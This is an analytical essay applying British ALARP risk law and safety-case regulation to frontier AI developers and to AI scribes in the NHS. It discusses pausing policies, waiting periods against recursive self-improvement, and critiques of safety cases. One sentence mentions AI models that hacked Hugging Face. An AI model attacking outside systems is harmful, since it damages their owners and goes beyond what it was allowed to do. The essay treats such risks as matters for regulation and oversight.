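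These reasons rest on an argument about total risk. Anthropic reasons that people are exposed to every developer's models, so a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe if others carry on without strong safeguards. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Suppose a careful developer is in the lead, and its next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A long pause would cut that to 1% but let a careless rival take the lead with a model that has a 5% chance. If only the leading model matters, perhaps because it shapes everything that comes after, the pause raises the risk from 2% to 5%. If each model is dangerous in its own right, the pause lowers the combined risk from about 7% to about 6%.

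The argument is therefore much stronger for some dangers than for others. The models that hacked Hugging Face would have done the same damage whether OpenAI was first or third in the race. The argument also concerns long pauses, but a developer that spends an extra 20% on part of its computing is still competing. When Anthropic changed its policy, it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Something closer to it came in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

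Under ALARP, a developer that falls behind competitors because it took a safety measure could count little of that loss as sacrifice. The Court of Appeal held in *Howe* that a company's finances cannot lower the standard of care it owes, and it is hard to see why its market position should. A scaffolding firm can't justify leaving off guard rails by pointing to a rival that leaves them off and is winning the contracts. If it could, every firm's duty would fall towards that of the least careful firm in the market.

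Some of the loss is still money, which Asquith's definition of sacrifice includes. The wages and computing time wasted during a pause plainly count, and sales lost while the product is late probably do too. It is doubtful whether the developer can also count customers it permanently loses to a competitor that skipped the safeguard, and the reasoning in *Howe* suggests it should not.

The claim that a pause would increase the total danger needs a different answer because it concerns the safeguard's benefit. HSE subtracts from that benefit any risk the safeguard creates elsewhere, but only to the extent that the duty holder controls that risk, and a developer doesn't control its rivals. The nuclear guidance leaves out wider effects on society. Anthropic's chief executive opposes a halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly because authoritarian states might build AI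 first. That reason therefore also falls outside the test, though a government could weigh it.

This boundary is sensible where one regulator covers every firm, since the regulator can deal with careless rivals directly. Frontier AI has no such regulator, and Anthropic has a point that a developer could make matters worse by ignoring its rivals. But a developer that relies on this argument should show how long its lead is, how dangerous it thinks the rival models are, and how much its own pause would achieve. Anthropic committed to part of this. If it justifies going ahead partly by the risk from other developers, it must publish a comparison with them, and if that reasoning plays a major role, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve.

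The policy also set out when Anthropic would still delay a model. It would do so if it had a significant lead, or if all its close competitors could make strong arguments that they had contained catastrophic risk. If just one competitor adopted a better safeguard, Anthropic promised a significant effort to match it, provided that this cost no more than it had cost the competitor, but not necessarily a delay. Under ALARP, the competitor's bill would matter only as evidence of the likely price. Anthropic would have to compare its own cost with the risk removed. (By the end of May it had revised the policy three more times.)

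Both companies have since slowed down unilaterally. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data) for its next model by at least six weeks, to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic delays its next model* (2026).

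Anthropic could afford the six-week delay, having just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Under *Howe*, that wealth doesn't change the standard, but it makes it harder to believe that the delay would be ruinous. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, but this is only weak evidence that the delay cost little, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the same weekend (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

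### What users go without

Safeguards also burden the people who would have used the model. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September because demand for Astra had strained its computing capacity. When capacity is that short, chips used for monitoring can't serve customers. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, but some may have to wait because of it.

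The sacrifice in the ALARP test is the duty holder's own, so a user's lost convenience counts only where it loses the developer a sale. Adding the user's loss to the developer's can also count the same money twice. Suppose a user would pay $20 a month for a new model that is worth $50 a month to them, and a safeguard delays it by half a month. The user loses $25 of value but saves $10, for a net loss of $15. The developer loses that $10, so the total loss is $25. A developer that added its $10 to the user's full $25 would claim $35.

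Lost safety reduces a safeguard's benefit rather than counting as a sacrifice. If a filter prevents ten deaths a year from misuse but also blocks medical advice that would have saved four people, its net benefit is six lives. HSE's approach to transferred risks would have the developer subtract the four because it controls both effects. A developer that ignored those four deaths would overstate the filter's benefit and might choose it over a more precise one.

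Cures that a delayed model might have found are the hardest benefits to weigh. Amodei trained as a biologist and entered AI because he believed it would become the best way to speed up medical research. If he is right, a six-week delay could lead to deaths. But undiscovered cures are as speculative as catastrophes that have never happened, so a developer should hold claims about both to the same standard of evidence.

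Developers are also poorly placed to make this calculation, because they profit from a high estimate of the benefits. Under its February policy, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. Outsiders review the reasoning only in some circumstances. Users can judge what a model is worth to them, but other people also bear some of the risk of its misuse. It would be better for the government to judge the wider benefits of AI, as it already does for new uses of radiation. The developer would then have to justify only its own costs.

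### From one company's sacrifice to good practice

Once a regulator recognises one developer's safeguard as good practice, other developers can no longer use a cost calculation to avoid it. A shared rule also removes most of the competitive loss. Suppose that waiting 60 days before using a new model costs a developer $300 million directly and another $2 billion in business from customers who switch to rivals that didn't wait. With a factor of 10, if the lost customers counted, the wait would be compulsory only if it reduced the risk of the $1.5 billion harm by at least about 15 percentage points. If every rival has to wait too, only the $300 million remains, and a reduction of 2 points is enough.

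Amodei's November essay proposes a rule of this kind to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei wants a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will start with a voluntary version. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at improving later ones. In a passage quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), Amodei argues that even 14 days is long enough to stop a new model from immediately improving its successor, and gives researchers more time to study the model.

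Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer inadequate almost beyond words, and compares it to a driver in thick fog near a cliff slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes the dangerous stretch might last another six generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days to between a year and a year and a half. Even the longer waits would help only if researchers could find a model's faults in that time and the developer then acted on them.

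On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that a developer show it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They want shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind, and mention that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

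An inspector could do nothing with the OpenAI proposal as it stands. They could check the 14-day wait from a developer's logs, but the wait binds only Anthropic, which can abandon it as it abandoned the promise to pause. Amodei also wants the law to require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, and those evaluators could do the checking. Good practice is only a minimum under ALARP, and Amodei treats legal compliance similarly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care.

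Safety practices can also spread without a law. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. But companies can also copy a retreat from safety commitments. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes one reaction to the February decision, which is to ask why anyone else should promise to pause if Anthropic can't.

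Under ALARP, the regulator rather than the industry decides what counts as good practice. This matters because if lawmakers adopted what the most cautious developer already does, they would set the wait at 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period that developer's chief executive has proposed for everyone.

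## How safety case regimes work, and where they already cover AI assistants

To hold a company to the ALARP test, a regulator must see how the company reached its decision. In most workplaces, HSE learns this only when an inspector visits or someone gets hurt. In a few very dangerous industries, the company must set out its reasoning in a safety case, which an authority examines. No safety case regime covers frontier models as such, but one does cover assistants used on nuclear sites, and English hospitals must follow a looser version when they use AI to write up consultations.

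### The law sets the aim

A prescriptive rule specifies what a duty holder must do, such as fix a handrail 900 millimetres above the stairs. An inspector can check this with a tape measure. But the rule does not cover hazards its drafters did not foresee, and a firm that obeys it has little reason to look for them.

Goal-setting regulation, such as the 1974 Act, sets the required result and leaves the duty holder to choose the means and show that they work. According to HSE Network (2026), a news site for safety professionals, HSE reasons that whoever creates a risk is best placed to manage it. However, this approach requires firms to employ people who can build a sound argument, and regulators to employ people who can find its flaws. A small firm might prefer a rule that specifies exactly what to do, such as how high to build a handrail.

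### From reactors to oil platforms

As Feakins and colleagues recount, Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year prohibits running a reactor without a licence. Today's licences require the operator to produce a safety case, stay within the operating limits it sets and review it periodically.

The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers on the platform removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded, the fire burst the pipelines connecting the platform to others, and 167 people died.

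Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found that the existing rules concentrated on individual pieces of equipment. No one had to show that the whole platform worked safely, including the paperwork that should have told the night shift about the valve. Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case. Regulations made in 1992 barred operators, after a transition period, from running an offshore installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case. The operator remains responsible for safety after HSE accepts the case.

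Safety cases have since spread to other fields, including self-driving cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

### The life of a safety case

If the solvent tank from the earlier example stood on a large chemical site, the operator would have to send the authorities a "safety report", which serves as a safety case. The operator starts with a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong, what harm would follow and what is being done about it. HSE's withdrawn guidance described how some firms then identified every possible major accident, judged roughly how serious each was, and chose a representative few to study in detail. For example, overfilling the tank might represent several ways vapour could escape. This saves work, but the firm could overlook an accident that doesn't resemble the ones it studied.

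The firm next decides on safeguards. Its analysis must be more thorough the closer the risk is to the tolerability limit. For a small risk, a description in words may be enough. For a large one, HSE expected a full calculation of how often each accident would happen and how many people it would kill. The firm then argues in writing that these safeguards are sufficient and collects supporting evidence, such as test records for the shut-off device and training records for the operators.

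A team of HSE assessors examined the report and decided together whether the firm had shown that its risks were ALARP. They considered the firm's arguments, the level of risk and any safeguards that the firm had missed. HSE had commissioned one database of possible safeguards and another of their costs, so assessors did not have to rely on the firm's own list. The authorities can prohibit operation if the firm's precautions are seriously deficient.

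Once the tank is in use, the firm must operate it as the safety report describes. The report's argument might depend on operators never filling the tank beyond 85% and testing the shut-off device every six months. If they skip the tests, the argument no longer applies to the tank.

The firm must review the report at least every five years, and sooner if something important changes. Suppose the report assumes the shut-off device fails one test in a hundred, but it fails two of the next four. No one has been hurt, but the report's risk estimate is now much too low, and the firm has to reconsider safeguards it had rejected as too expensive.

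### How to argue that a risk is ALARP

In the ALARP part of a safety case, the firm has to explain what it decided not to do. Suppose the firm uses a disproportion factor of 3 and has fitted the shut-off device, which leaves about £41,000 of expected harm over the tank's remaining 25 years. Its list of further options might look like this, with invented costs.

| Further option | Cost | Expected harm averted | Cost divided by benefit | Decision |
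|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular emergency drills | £20,000 | £10,300 | 1.9 | Adopt |
| A second shut-off device | £400,000 | At most £30,900 | At least 13 | Reject |
| Moving the offices away from the tank | £3 million | At most £30,900 | At least 97 | Reject |

The last two options can avert harm worth at most £30,900 because the drills have already averted a quarter of the remaining harm. The firm has to recalculate the benefits each time it adopts an option, or it will count the same lives twice.

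The table shows an assessor which assumptions to question. Moving the offices would be grossly disproportionate even if explosions were ten times as likely as the firm thinks. But if they were only five times as likely, a perfect second device would cost 2.6 times its benefit, and the firm would have to fit it. The firm therefore needs much better evidence about how often tanks overfill than about the price of new offices.

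Such assumptions can be hard to find in a safety case that is hundreds of pages long, so engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The usual method is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles contain goals, which are claims the firm wants to establish. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how smaller goals together support a larger one. Circles contain evidence, which GSN calls "solutions". Rounded boxes contain context, and ovals contain assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a goal means that it still needs support.

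Written as an indented list, the argument for the tank would look like this:

- Goal: The risk of an explosion from overfilling is ALARP.
  - Context: The firm will store one named solvent in this tank for 25 years.
  - Strategy: Compare the risk with the tolerability limit, the safeguards with good practice, and each further option with its cost.
    - Goal: The risk to the most exposed worker is below the tolerability limit.
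      - Solution: The risk calculation.
    - Goal: The firm has identified the ways in which the tank could overfill.
      - Solution: The hazard log and a review by an outside engineer.
    - Goal: The tank meets current good practice.
      - Solution: An inspection against the industry standard.
    - Goal: Every option that the firm rejected would cost grossly more than its benefit.
      - Assumption: With the shut-off device, an explosion happens once in 10,000 years.
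      - Justification: The risk is well below the limit, so a factor of 3 is high enough.
      - Solution: The table of options, with suppliers' quotations.

The diagram shows the argument's structure, but the argument may still be wrong. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote model safety arguments for autonomous systems under a contract with Britain's defence laboratory, use a similar notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. They also have the writer record "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a record of three explosions at similar tanks. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that the claim is false, such as the fact that the accident figures come from tanks holding a less volatile liquid. The writer must then answer each defeater with more evidence or a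 narrower claim.

### Two safety cases for health software

The English health service has required safety cases for software since 2009. Under a standard called DCB0129, the manufacturer assesses the clinical risks of its product, and under DCB0160, the hospital or general practice that uses the product assesses the risks of using it there. Each party keeps a hazard log, presents its conclusions in a clinical safety case, and must appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer has to be a senior clinician with training in managing clinical risk.

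The two assessments are separate because a manufacturer can show that its product sends test results correctly, but it can't know that a particular practice has nobody to read them on Fridays. The practice therefore starts with the manufacturer's hazard log and adds the hazards that arise from its own staff, patients and other software.

These standards are weaker than the offshore regime because no outside authority has to accept the safety case before the software goes into use. NHS England describes compliance as mandatory, but its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" the standards, which means they must take them seriously but can depart from them for a good reason. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply and extended it to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects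 to use these powers when it revises the standards.

In 2025 NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All 11 groups wanted the requirements to remain mandatory, but they consistently found the means of enforcement insufficient. They also identified AI governance as a critical gap. A public consultation on the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to SCSC, a club for safety engineers.

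### AI that writes up consultations

An "ambient scribe" listens to a conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it and drafts a note for the patient's record. Many scribes use general-purpose language models, and some also draft letters or suggest diagnosis codes. NHS England first issued guidance on ambient scribes in April 2025 (HTN, *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption*, 2025) and has since updated it.

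NHS England's current *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies both safety standards to scribes. A hospital must obtain the supplier's safety case and write its own, with a hazard log and a plan for monitoring the scribe in use. These requirements also apply to trials, which may last no more than four months. Suppliers certify themselves for a national register, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete, so a hospital can't treat a listing as proof of safety.

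The hazard log has to cover more than misheard words. NHS England warns about scribes mistaking hypothetical statements for confirmed diagnoses. For example, a patient might say, "If it turns out to be cancer, I'd want to tell my daughter first", and the scribe might record a diagnosis of cancer. NHS England also lists missing information, poor performance with some accents and speech disorders, and users who trust the output too much. A clinician might also change what the product does by typing an instruction. If the clinician asks a note-taking scribe what the consultation missed, it may start suggesting diagnoses that no one has tested it for.

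NHS England's main safeguard is for the user to review and approve each draft before anyone acts on it. People who oversee AI often stop checking carefully, so a hospital's safety case needs evidence that the review works. The hospital could test clinicians the way weld inspectors are tested, by inserting known errors into practice notes and counting how many the clinicians catch. NHS England already asks hospitals to audit notes regularly and to collect their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

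The safety case also has to stay current as the product changes. In July 2026 NHS England and the medicines regulator wrote to hospital boards, telling them to secure contractual rights to check performance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates its AI model (letter reproduced in NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, 2026). Without those rights, a hospital's safety case could cover a model that the supplier has already replaced.

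### What the health standards accept as residual risk

The two standards' specifications do not contain the ALARP test. Safehand's *ALARP in digital health* (2018), written by a clinical safety consultant, explains that only the accompanying guidance discusses it. The health service's digital body nevertheless regularly proposed it as the test for accepting risk. Safehand warns manufacturers that they can't reject a safeguard merely because it is inconvenient or "not on the roadmap".

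A safety officer usually rates each hazard on a grid of likelihood and consequence. A safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* contains a typical grid, with ratings from 1 to 5. A risk rated 1 needs no further action. A risk rated 2 is tolerable "where cost of further reduction outweighs benefits gained". A risk rated 3 is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical, and a risk rated 4 or 5 is unacceptable.

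The rule for a rating of 2 is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, not ALARP. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI scribe for 400,000 consultations a year. One draft in 2,000 contains a serious mistake about a medicine, or 200 a year. Clinicians catch 180 of these, and on average 1% of the 20 they miss cause a severe injury, so the group expects one such injury every five years.

The supplier offers a screen on which the clinician confirms each medicine separately. It takes five seconds per consultation, or about 556 hours a year, which costs £55,600 at £100 an hour. It would halve the number of missed mistakes. If the group values a severe injury at £300,000, the screen averts £30,000 of harm a year and costs nearly 1.9 times its benefit. The group may do without the screen under the rule for a rating of 2, but would have to use it under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 2.

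The group's rating of 2 may not be justified. The grid describes likelihood in words such as "possible" or "negligible", without giving a period or a number of uses, so the rating for the same hazard depends on which period or number of uses the safety officer assumes.

| What the safety officer counts | Likelihood | Consequence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultation | Very low | Major: one patient severely injured | 2 |
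| One hospital group for a year | Low | Major: one patient severely injured | 3 |
| A hundred such groups for a year | Very high | Catastrophic: several patients severely injured | 5 |

With a rating of 3, the group would have to adopt the screen, because five seconds of checking is clearly practical. That rule is stricter than ALARP because it doesn't mention cost. With a rating of 5, no one could use the scribe until someone had reduced the risk. That rating depends on counting 20 injuries in different hospitals as one hazard. The supplier is better placed than any one hospital to count injuries this way, so its safety case should state how many consultations its ratings assume.

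### When a scribe is a medical device

Until this summer, many scribes also had to meet medical device rules. According to SSLMCs, which represents general practitioners, NHS England told the health service in June 2025 that any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least Class 1 status, the lowest category of device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) took a different position on 29 July 2026.

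MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) treats a scribe as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose. A product that transcribes and summarises a consultation for a clinician to check is not a medical device, but one that suggests diagnoses is, and so is an agent that orders tests without asking anyone. An ordinary summarising scribe also becomes a medical device if its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even though its function is the same.

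The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that a summary is never a neutral record, because the AI scribe selects which parts of the conversation count as important. If it leaves out a symptom, the next doctor may make the wrong diagnosis. The college also expects more of the responsibility for mistakes to fall on individual clinicians and hospitals.

The college is right that an omission can mislead a doctor just as a bad suggestion can. But the change removes less outside scrutiny than it might seem to, because only devices in Class IIa and above need independent certification. The greater loss is oversight after sale, when device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Makers of ordinary scribes no longer have those duties. The two health software standards still apply to these makers,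 so a hospital now depends more on its own safety case and the supplier's. NHS England has promised example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes during 2026 and 2027 (NHS England).

### AI on nuclear sites and in other workplaces

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) already has the power to examine an operator's safety case, so it doesn't need a new law to regulate an AI tool that affects nuclear safety. Research it commissioned in 2021 found its approach to AI "fundamentally sound", though with room for improvement (ONR). Deciding what a good argument looks like is harder. After a trial project in 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency reported that there was "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. An operator therefore has to argue much of its case from first principles.

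ONR has been trying to fill this gap through "sandboxing", in which regulators and companies work out together how to show that a new technology is safe before anyone relies on it. In May 2026 it published the results of a seven-month project on AI for computer vision and data classification (ONR, 2026). These are narrow tools, closer to the weld model than to a general-purpose assistant. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* also suggests that new methods could improve safety by speeding up the work of making old nuclear facilities less hazardous. If an AI tool let an operator empty a decaying waste store two years sooner, the operator would have to include those two years of avoided risk in its ALARP argument.

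HSE took part in the same project. Its remit covers AI used at work and AI in the design, manufacture and supply of work machinery (HSE). With support from the AI Security Institute, it has also studied how AI affects process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at major hazard sites (HSE).

Both regulators regulate an assistant mainly through the company that uses it. If a chemical firm let a general-purpose assistant write its tank-filling procedures, the firm would have to cover that use in its safety report and explain which errors it expected its operators to catch. It would also need to know how often the assistant made those errors and when the model was going to change. The model's developer may be the only one who knows, and if it won't share that information, the firm can't include it in the report.

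## Are safety cases paper exercises?

A regulator who reads a safety case sees what the duty holder chose to write down. Critics say that many safety cases are therefore paper exercises, which reassure the reader without reducing the danger. Their main example is the safety case for a British military aircraft that caught fire in flight two years after the Ministry of Defence (MOD) accepted the document.

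### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft dating from the 1960s, refuelled in the air during a routine mission over Afghanistan. Leaking fuel then touched a hot pipe low in the fuselage and ignited. The crew couldn't reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

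Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, traces the danger to design changes from the 1960s onwards that could bring fuel into contact with pipes at 400 degrees. Nimrods leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to regard the leaks as normal. The safety case was the best opportunity to notice the problem before it killed anyone.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the safety case with a project team at the MOD. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. None of the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, took part, and very few knew the document existed.

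BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. One of these was Hazard H73, a fire around the duct that contained the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the misleading impression that the job was complete to the project team and QinetiQ, who signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Nobody had used the case to ask whether that part of the aircraft needed a fire suppression system, although fuel and very hot pipes lay close together there.

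In a passage quoted by the defence news site Bruxelles2 (2009), the review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because by 2004 the aircraft were older and harder to maintain, and the RAF was flying them more intensively.

### Twelve faults and a new name

Haddon-Cave found twelve similar weaknesses in military safety cases generally. The documents were too long and obscurely written, and they covered trivial hazards in as much detail as catastrophic ones. The consultants who wrote the safety cases might never have seen the aircraft and got too little help from the people who flew and repaired it, and the cost was out of proportion to the risk. The cases for old aircraft consisted largely of decades-old design papers and left out the effects of age. Many cases were written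 only to satisfy a rule, started from the assumption that the equipment was safe, and went unused once they were finished. Auditors checked the process and paid little attention to the substance.

Some consultants padded their reports to justify their invoices and to add what Haddon-Cave calls a "thud factor". Lord Cullen had already heard many of the same complaints at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

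Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" in the 2017 speech and wanted to keep them, but to make them short, proportionate and easy to understand. The armed forces would write them in-house, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. Each aircraft type would have a single case, backed by one risk register. Haddon-Cave also proposed renaming them "risk cases", because their purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety.

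The MOD accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), including a new approach to safety cases, which were to be renamed "risk cases". But Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later reviewed risk cases and rejected them. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* still uses the old name, and its definition is almost the same as the one Haddon-Cave wanted to replace.

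The manual says that people in military aviation had used the term "safety case" inconsistently and with various prefixes, which risked confusing safety management. Another name could have increased that risk.

The proposed definition of a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" was also flawed. The author would still have to confirm something, but would no longer have to make a structured argument about a given use in a given setting, which gives readers something specific to challenge. Keeping the old definition didn't solve the problem either. The Military Aviation Authority found that too many safety cases still collected evidence without connecting it to the claim that the aircraft was safe.

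### Leveson's case against arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks that the problem lies in the method itself. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. Her slides for a talk on certifying software (Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*) set out the core of her objection, and her later writing adds to it. Put together, it has five premises:

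1. It is always possible to argue that a system is safe and to produce evidence for this, whether or not it is true.
2. People look for evidence that supports the goal they have set themselves, and interpret what they find in its favour. Psychologists call this confirmation bias.
3. The author of a safety case has the goal of showing that the system is safe, and so tends to overlook evidence that it isn't.
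4. The regulator starts from the author's argument and the author's selection of evidence, and seldom has the staff to look for what is missing.
5. Work on the argument takes the place of work on how the system could fail.

Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument that it is safe.

The second premise has wide support, including from people who work with safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the regulator. On an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) doubted that the US government would ever pay for enough people able to judge safety cases. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) cites another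 American critic, who opposed safety cases for the US petrochemical industry because its regulator lacked resources.

The fifth premise describes what MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* calls a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. The premise is about how employees spend their time, so it is true of some organisations and false of others. An engineer who discovers a missing valve while writing the argument is also helping to make the system safe.

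As an alternative, Leveson wants engineers to start from the ways a system could cause harm and build in constraints to prevent them. She developed a method for this, and her slides describe its use on an American missile defence system. The analysis found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that the programme delayed deployment and testing for six months. In many of those scenarios every component worked as intended, so a search for broken parts would have missed them. This is a good example of safety analysis changing a decision, although the account comes from the method's inventor.

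Leveson also claims, less convincingly, that a required process avoids confirmation bias because engineers have to follow it and do not choose what to tell the regulator. Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, replied in the same thread that a developer can run every required review and produce beautiful records even if the reviews are poor. In the Nimrod case, for example, BAE Systems listed the fatal hazard, as a required process would have required, but left it open.

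### Documents that can't bring bad news

Safety researcher Andrew Rae and his colleague David Provan distinguish "safety work", such as filling in forms and holding audits, from the safety of the work itself. An organisation can do more safety work without making the work itself safer. In *Safety Cases* (2014), Rae recommends choosing evidence that would probably have revealed a problem if there had been one. He also asked other engineers on the list how often they had seen a safety analysis show that a nearly finished design was inadequate.

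A favourable safety case is informative only if dangerous systems tend to get unfavourable ones. Suppose that 10% of the systems submitted to a regulator are dangerous, and that 99% of the safe ones get a favourable case. If 95% of the dangerous ones also get one, a favourable case lowers the chance that a system is dangerous only from 10% to 9.6%. If just 20% of them do, the chance falls to about 2.2%, even though the favourable cases could look exactly the same in both scenarios.

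Some forms of argument are especially unlikely to turn up bad news. In an episode of their podcast, The Safety of Work, Rae and Provan discuss the argument that a previous system was safe, that nobody has changed anything major, and that the new system is therefore safe. The argument is legitimate if both claims are true, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier judgment, such as "safe anyway". The supplier of an AI assistant might use the same argument after each update, and a hospital would then be relying on a comparison with a model that nobody had properly tested.

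AI assistants could also make paper exercises much easier to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest in *Safety Cases* that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their systems better, and that automating the writing could lose this benefit. A firm that asks an assistant to write its safety case might get a document as good as its engineers would have written, without the engineers learning anything more about the system.

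### Is the method at fault, or the way people use it?

Peter Wilkinson regulated North Sea oil and gas for HSE for ten years after Piper Alpha. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he objects that Leveson relies too heavily on the Nimrod, which had a seriously flawed kind of safety case. Consultants and manufacturers can write a case for a finished product without learning anything that would change it. In offshore regimes, by contrast, the regulator rigorously challenges each case to counteract the author's bias.

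The Nimrod did have an independent adviser, but BAE Systems misled the adviser. The reforms that the MOD accepted included a new independent authority for military airworthiness, so the ministry evidently agreed that the old arrangements had lacked an effective challenger. This supports Wilkinson's reply, but it also means that the quality of a safety case depends on how well the person assigned to find fault with it does that job.

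The researchers who developed safety cases in the 1990s wanted the case to grow with the design, so Habli and colleagues reject the criticism that engineers write it only at the end of development. If an engineer working on the case in the second month of a project discovers that nothing would put out a fire in a certain bay, adding a suppression system costs little. After 30 years of service, the same discovery means rebuilding a fleet, and the engineer has a strong reason to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

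Habli and colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a real danger. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) responds with a process in which safety case authors look for ways the system may be unsafe. This addresses Leveson's third premise by changing the author's goal. The two sides are then close, because a safety case written this way would contain much of the analysis that Leveson wants.

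Prescriptive rules are open to the same abuse. Wilkinson points out that they amount to a claim that anyone who follows them will be safe, which is as hard to prove as any safety case. Sujan and colleagues note that critics say rule-based regulation encourages bureaucracy in which nobody properly understands the risks. Leveson's best counterexample is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record and doesn't use safety cases. Wilkinson replies that one organisation runs those submarines and they come in only a few classes, whereas dozens of companies run oil platforms that are nearly all different. A rulebook for frontier AI models would also go out of date sooner than one for submarines, because the models change faster.

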